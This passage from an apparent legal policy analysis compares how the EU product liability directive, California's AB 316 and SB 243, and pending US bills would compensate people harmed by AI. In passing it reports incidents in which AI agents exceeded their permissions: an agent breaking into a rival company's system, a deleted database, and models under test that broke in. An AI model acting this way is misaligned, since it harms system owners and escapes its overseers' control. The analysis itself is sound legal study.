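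The directive's rule on shared responsibility is more generous to victims, because a third party's fault does not reduce what the manufacturer owes them. In the Tesla case, the jury made the company pay only about a third of the compensation. Under the directive, the same findings would have made Tesla owe the victims the whole amount, and it could then have tried to recover the driver's share. Companies also cannot cap this liability in their terms of service.

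### What the directive leaves out

Only human beings can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, or loss of data not used for work. Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not count.

None of the travel firm's three problems would qualify. The false refund rule and the wrong ticket cost the customer only money, and the rival whose system the AI agent entered is a company. PocketOS could not claim for its deleted database either. Job applicants rejected by software would have to rely on discrimination law.

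Hugging Face would meet a further obstacle. A manufacturer is not liable for a product that it neither marketed nor put into service, and OpenAI was still testing the models that broke in. The directive is therefore most useful to someone like a teenager harmed by a chatbot, and offers little remedy for most of the harm that AI agents have done so far.

The directive also does not guarantee that victims are compensated when a manufacturer is insolvent. Member states may set up compensation schemes for these victims, but they don't have to, and the directive does not require AI companies to buy insurance.

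### Which countries have enacted it

In early September 2026, Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), lawyers at Reed Smith, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had shown no public sign of progress.

Germany has since joined the first group. Its parliament passed the law on October 8 and the government published it on October 27 (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Austria had only a ministry draft by December 4. A Swedish parliamentary committee has backed a bill that would take effect on January 1, 2027, about three weeks after the deadline (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026).

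Delay matters because a directive does not by itself let one private party sue another. An Austrian injured by a new chatbot in mid-December might have to rely on the old law. Judges must interpret that law, as far as its wording allows, in line with the directive. The victim could also try to sue the state for the delay.

National versions should be nearly identical, but Lanphear and colleagues point out that Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from the presumption about difficult proof. That could make the presumption easier to use in those countries, if the EU's courts accept the change. Finland also doesn't allow manufacturers to argue in their defence that nobody could have discovered the defect.

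### The proposal that Brussels withdrew

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's proven carelessness had caused what its system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, saying it saw no prospect of agreement. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the withdrawal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

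Jahangir (2026) writes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents with AI agents have intensified the debate over who is responsible for harm during testing. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants them to cover testing and development, the gap that the Hugging Face incident exposed. Soares (2026) reports in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* that the Commission defended the withdrawal. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that Europe already has a full rulebook in its AI Act.

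Kokalari's answer is incomplete because the AI Act regulates companies and gives injured people no right to compensation. But bringing back the 2022 text would achieve less than its supporters suggest, because it left each country to decide which losses negligence law covers. German negligence law, for example, generally excludes purely financial loss.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's AB 316 took effect on January 1, 2026. When a plaintiff alleges that an AI system caused harm, a defendant who developed, modified or used the system may not argue that it caused the harm autonomously.

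AB 316 closes a fairly small gap. American courts already treat software as a tool, and the Canadian tribunal in the Air Canada case rejected much the same defence without needing a statute. AB 316 is still useful because it stops a company from arguing to a jury that the AI is to blame. It also covers everyone in the supply chain, so neither the travel firm nor the model's developer could defend itself over the break-in by arguing that the AI agent acted on its own.

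AB 316 does not itself make anyone liable; the plaintiff must still prove every element of a claim. The statute expressly preserves other defences and lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. A developer cannot argue that the AI did it by itself, but can still argue that no reasonable company would have expected the AI to do it. Both arguments may rest on the same evidence. A judge could exclude the first and admit the second, but a jury might see little difference between them. In the Hugging Face litigation, AB 316 would not stop OpenAI from disputing that the attack was foreseeable, which is likely to be the more important issue.

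### California's companion-chatbot law

SB 243 also took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts customer service bots, some video game characters and simple voice assistants. General chatbots such as ChatGPT probably fall within the definition when people use them as confidants, although a company could dispute this.

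The operator must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It may not run the chatbot without a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users at risk to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit content. From July 2027, the operator must report each year to the state's suicide prevention office.

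A person injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. The plaintiff does not have to prove that a chatbot company owes its users a duty. A violation could also support an ordinary negligence claim, because California courts presume carelessness when someone breaks a safety law and causes the kind of harm it was meant to prevent.

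The duties are modest. OpenAI says ChatGPT repeatedly referred Adam Raine to help, so a rule requiring referrals might not have changed much in his case. The extra protections for minors apply only if the operator knows the user is a minor, which gives companies some reason not to find out users' ages. SB 243 does not say when a chatbot should end a conversation or alert a parent, so juries will still have to decide that in negligence and product liability cases.

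### Two bills in Congress

US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue developers over defective designs, inadequate warnings and broken express promises. Deployers would be liable if they substantially changed a system or deliberately misused it. The federal government, state attorneys general and injured people could sue. The bill's definition of harm includes financial injury, so it would reach further than the EU directive or ordinary American product liability. States could still give victims stronger protection.

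If the bill passed, judges would no longer have to decide whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Plaintiffs would still have to prove a defect and show that it caused their injury. The bill also could not remove the First Amendment defence, since Congress cannot override the Constitution by calling something a product.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would apply before anyone is hurt. It would outlaw AI that far exceeds human abilities, along with systems that have certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

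The two bills deal with different dangers. The AI LEAD Act would help the family of someone injured by a badly designed chatbot, but like any liability law it gives a company little reason to prevent losses larger than its assets. A ban does not depend on what the company can pay, but Congress would have to define the forbidden systems in advance. Dickinson's warning about early statutes is most relevant here, because the definition could be too narrow to cover a dangerous system or so broad that it prohibits useful ones. In November the magazine Reason argued that the proposed ban would make some of today's AI illegal. It also reported that Casar now considers a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

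Neither bill has become law, and both will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. The AI LEAD Act will also need a new lead sponsor, because Durbin is retiring. Other drafts may replace it. A House Democrat has proposed a draft that would make it easier to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

### The executive order against state AI laws

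In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which aims to replace differing state AI laws with a single national policy. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court, and states whose laws the administration considers too burdensome could lose some federal broadband money. As Steptoe notes, the order also directed two White House advisers to draft a federal statute that would displace state AI laws. The order exempts child safety from that proposed statute, which may protect much of SB 243.

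The order cannot displace state law by itself. Only Congress, or an agency using power Congress gave it, can do that. The task force therefore has to persuade a judge that a state law conflicts with an existing federal statute or the Constitution.

The FTC's accuracy proposal is one attempt to create such a conflict. The order told the agency to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws requiring "alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models". TechFreedom's *Deceptive AI Policy Statement* (2026), a letter written before the proposal appeared, objected that nothing in Section 5 expressly displaces state law, and that courts have long upheld state consumer laws unless they cannot operate alongside federal law. It added that the agency's earlier policy statements had summarised decided cases, but none of its AI cases appeared to have produced a decision on the merits.

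TechFreedom also used Ferguson's own words against his agency. As a commissioner in 2024, he had complained that the FTC went too far by announcing "de facto rules" in a supposedly nonbinding statement. The letter asked the agency to take public comments first, and it later did.

Even if a court accepted the FTC's theory, most lawsuits against AI companies would be unaffected. Neither a negligence suit over a missing safeguard nor AB 316 requires anyone to alter a truthful output.

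### Would general laws survive preemption?

Congress, unlike the president, has the power to preempt state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would require audits of the leading developers twice a year, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

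A draft House bill would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Negligence, product liability and consumer protection laws apply to every kind of business, so on a natural reading they do not target AI development and would survive. SB 243 probably would too, because it regulates how companies run chatbots. AB 316 is more vulnerable because it names AI and applies to people who develop it, though a court might still let it apply to deployers.

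Supreme Court decisions show that the wording of a federal ban on state rules can determine whether injured people can still sue. In 2002 the Court held that a ban on certain state boat safety laws and regulations did not stop a negligence suit over a propeller without a guard. In 2008 it held that a ban on state "requirements" for medical devices that differ from federal ones did stop a suit over a catheter that burst, because a jury's verdict also imposes a requirement. The House draft's wording is closer to the boating statute's. If Congress instead barred state requirements "relating to" AI, it could exempt AI companies from much of tort law, as similar wording has protected airlines from state consumer protection suits.

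*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Senate draft that would impose a federal duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. If federal officials approved a model's safeguards and a state jury later found them careless, the company would argue that the verdict conflicts with the approval. A clause preserving state tort law would help the victim, but might not be enough. In 2000 the Supreme Court blocked a negligence suit over a car without a driver's airbag because the suit conflicted with a federal safety standard, even though the statute expressly preserved such suits.

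The safest bill for victims would therefore preserve general tort and consumer laws and state that meeting the federal standard is no defence to claims under them. None of these proposals is law, and any that this Congress does not pass will have to be reintroduced in the next.

In Europe, a ruling from the EU's highest court on whether a chatbot's harmful answer counts as software or only as information would do the most to settle the directive's reach. In California, an appellate court needs to decide how far a defendant can still use the autonomy argument under AB 316 by presenting it as an argument about foreseeability. The table shows how each measure would affect the main gaps.

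| Gap | EU directive (applies from December 9, 2026) | AB 316 and SB 243 (in force) | AI LEAD Act (pending) | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (pending) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Product status** | Closed: software is a product | Still open | Would close it nationwide | Not addressed |
| **Attribution** | Mostly closed for injuries from a defective product | AB 316 removes one defence | Would make developers, and some deployers, liable for defects | Not addressed |
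| **Proof** | Disclosure and presumptions | SB 243 creates specific duties for companion chatbots | Victims would still have to prove defect and causation | No injury needed |
| **Financial loss** | Excluded | Covered only if it results from a breach of SB 243 | Would be covered | Not addressed |
| **Catastrophic harm** | Compensation limited by what the company can pay | Not addressed | Compensation limited by what the company can pay | Would prohibit the systems that Congress considers most dangerous |
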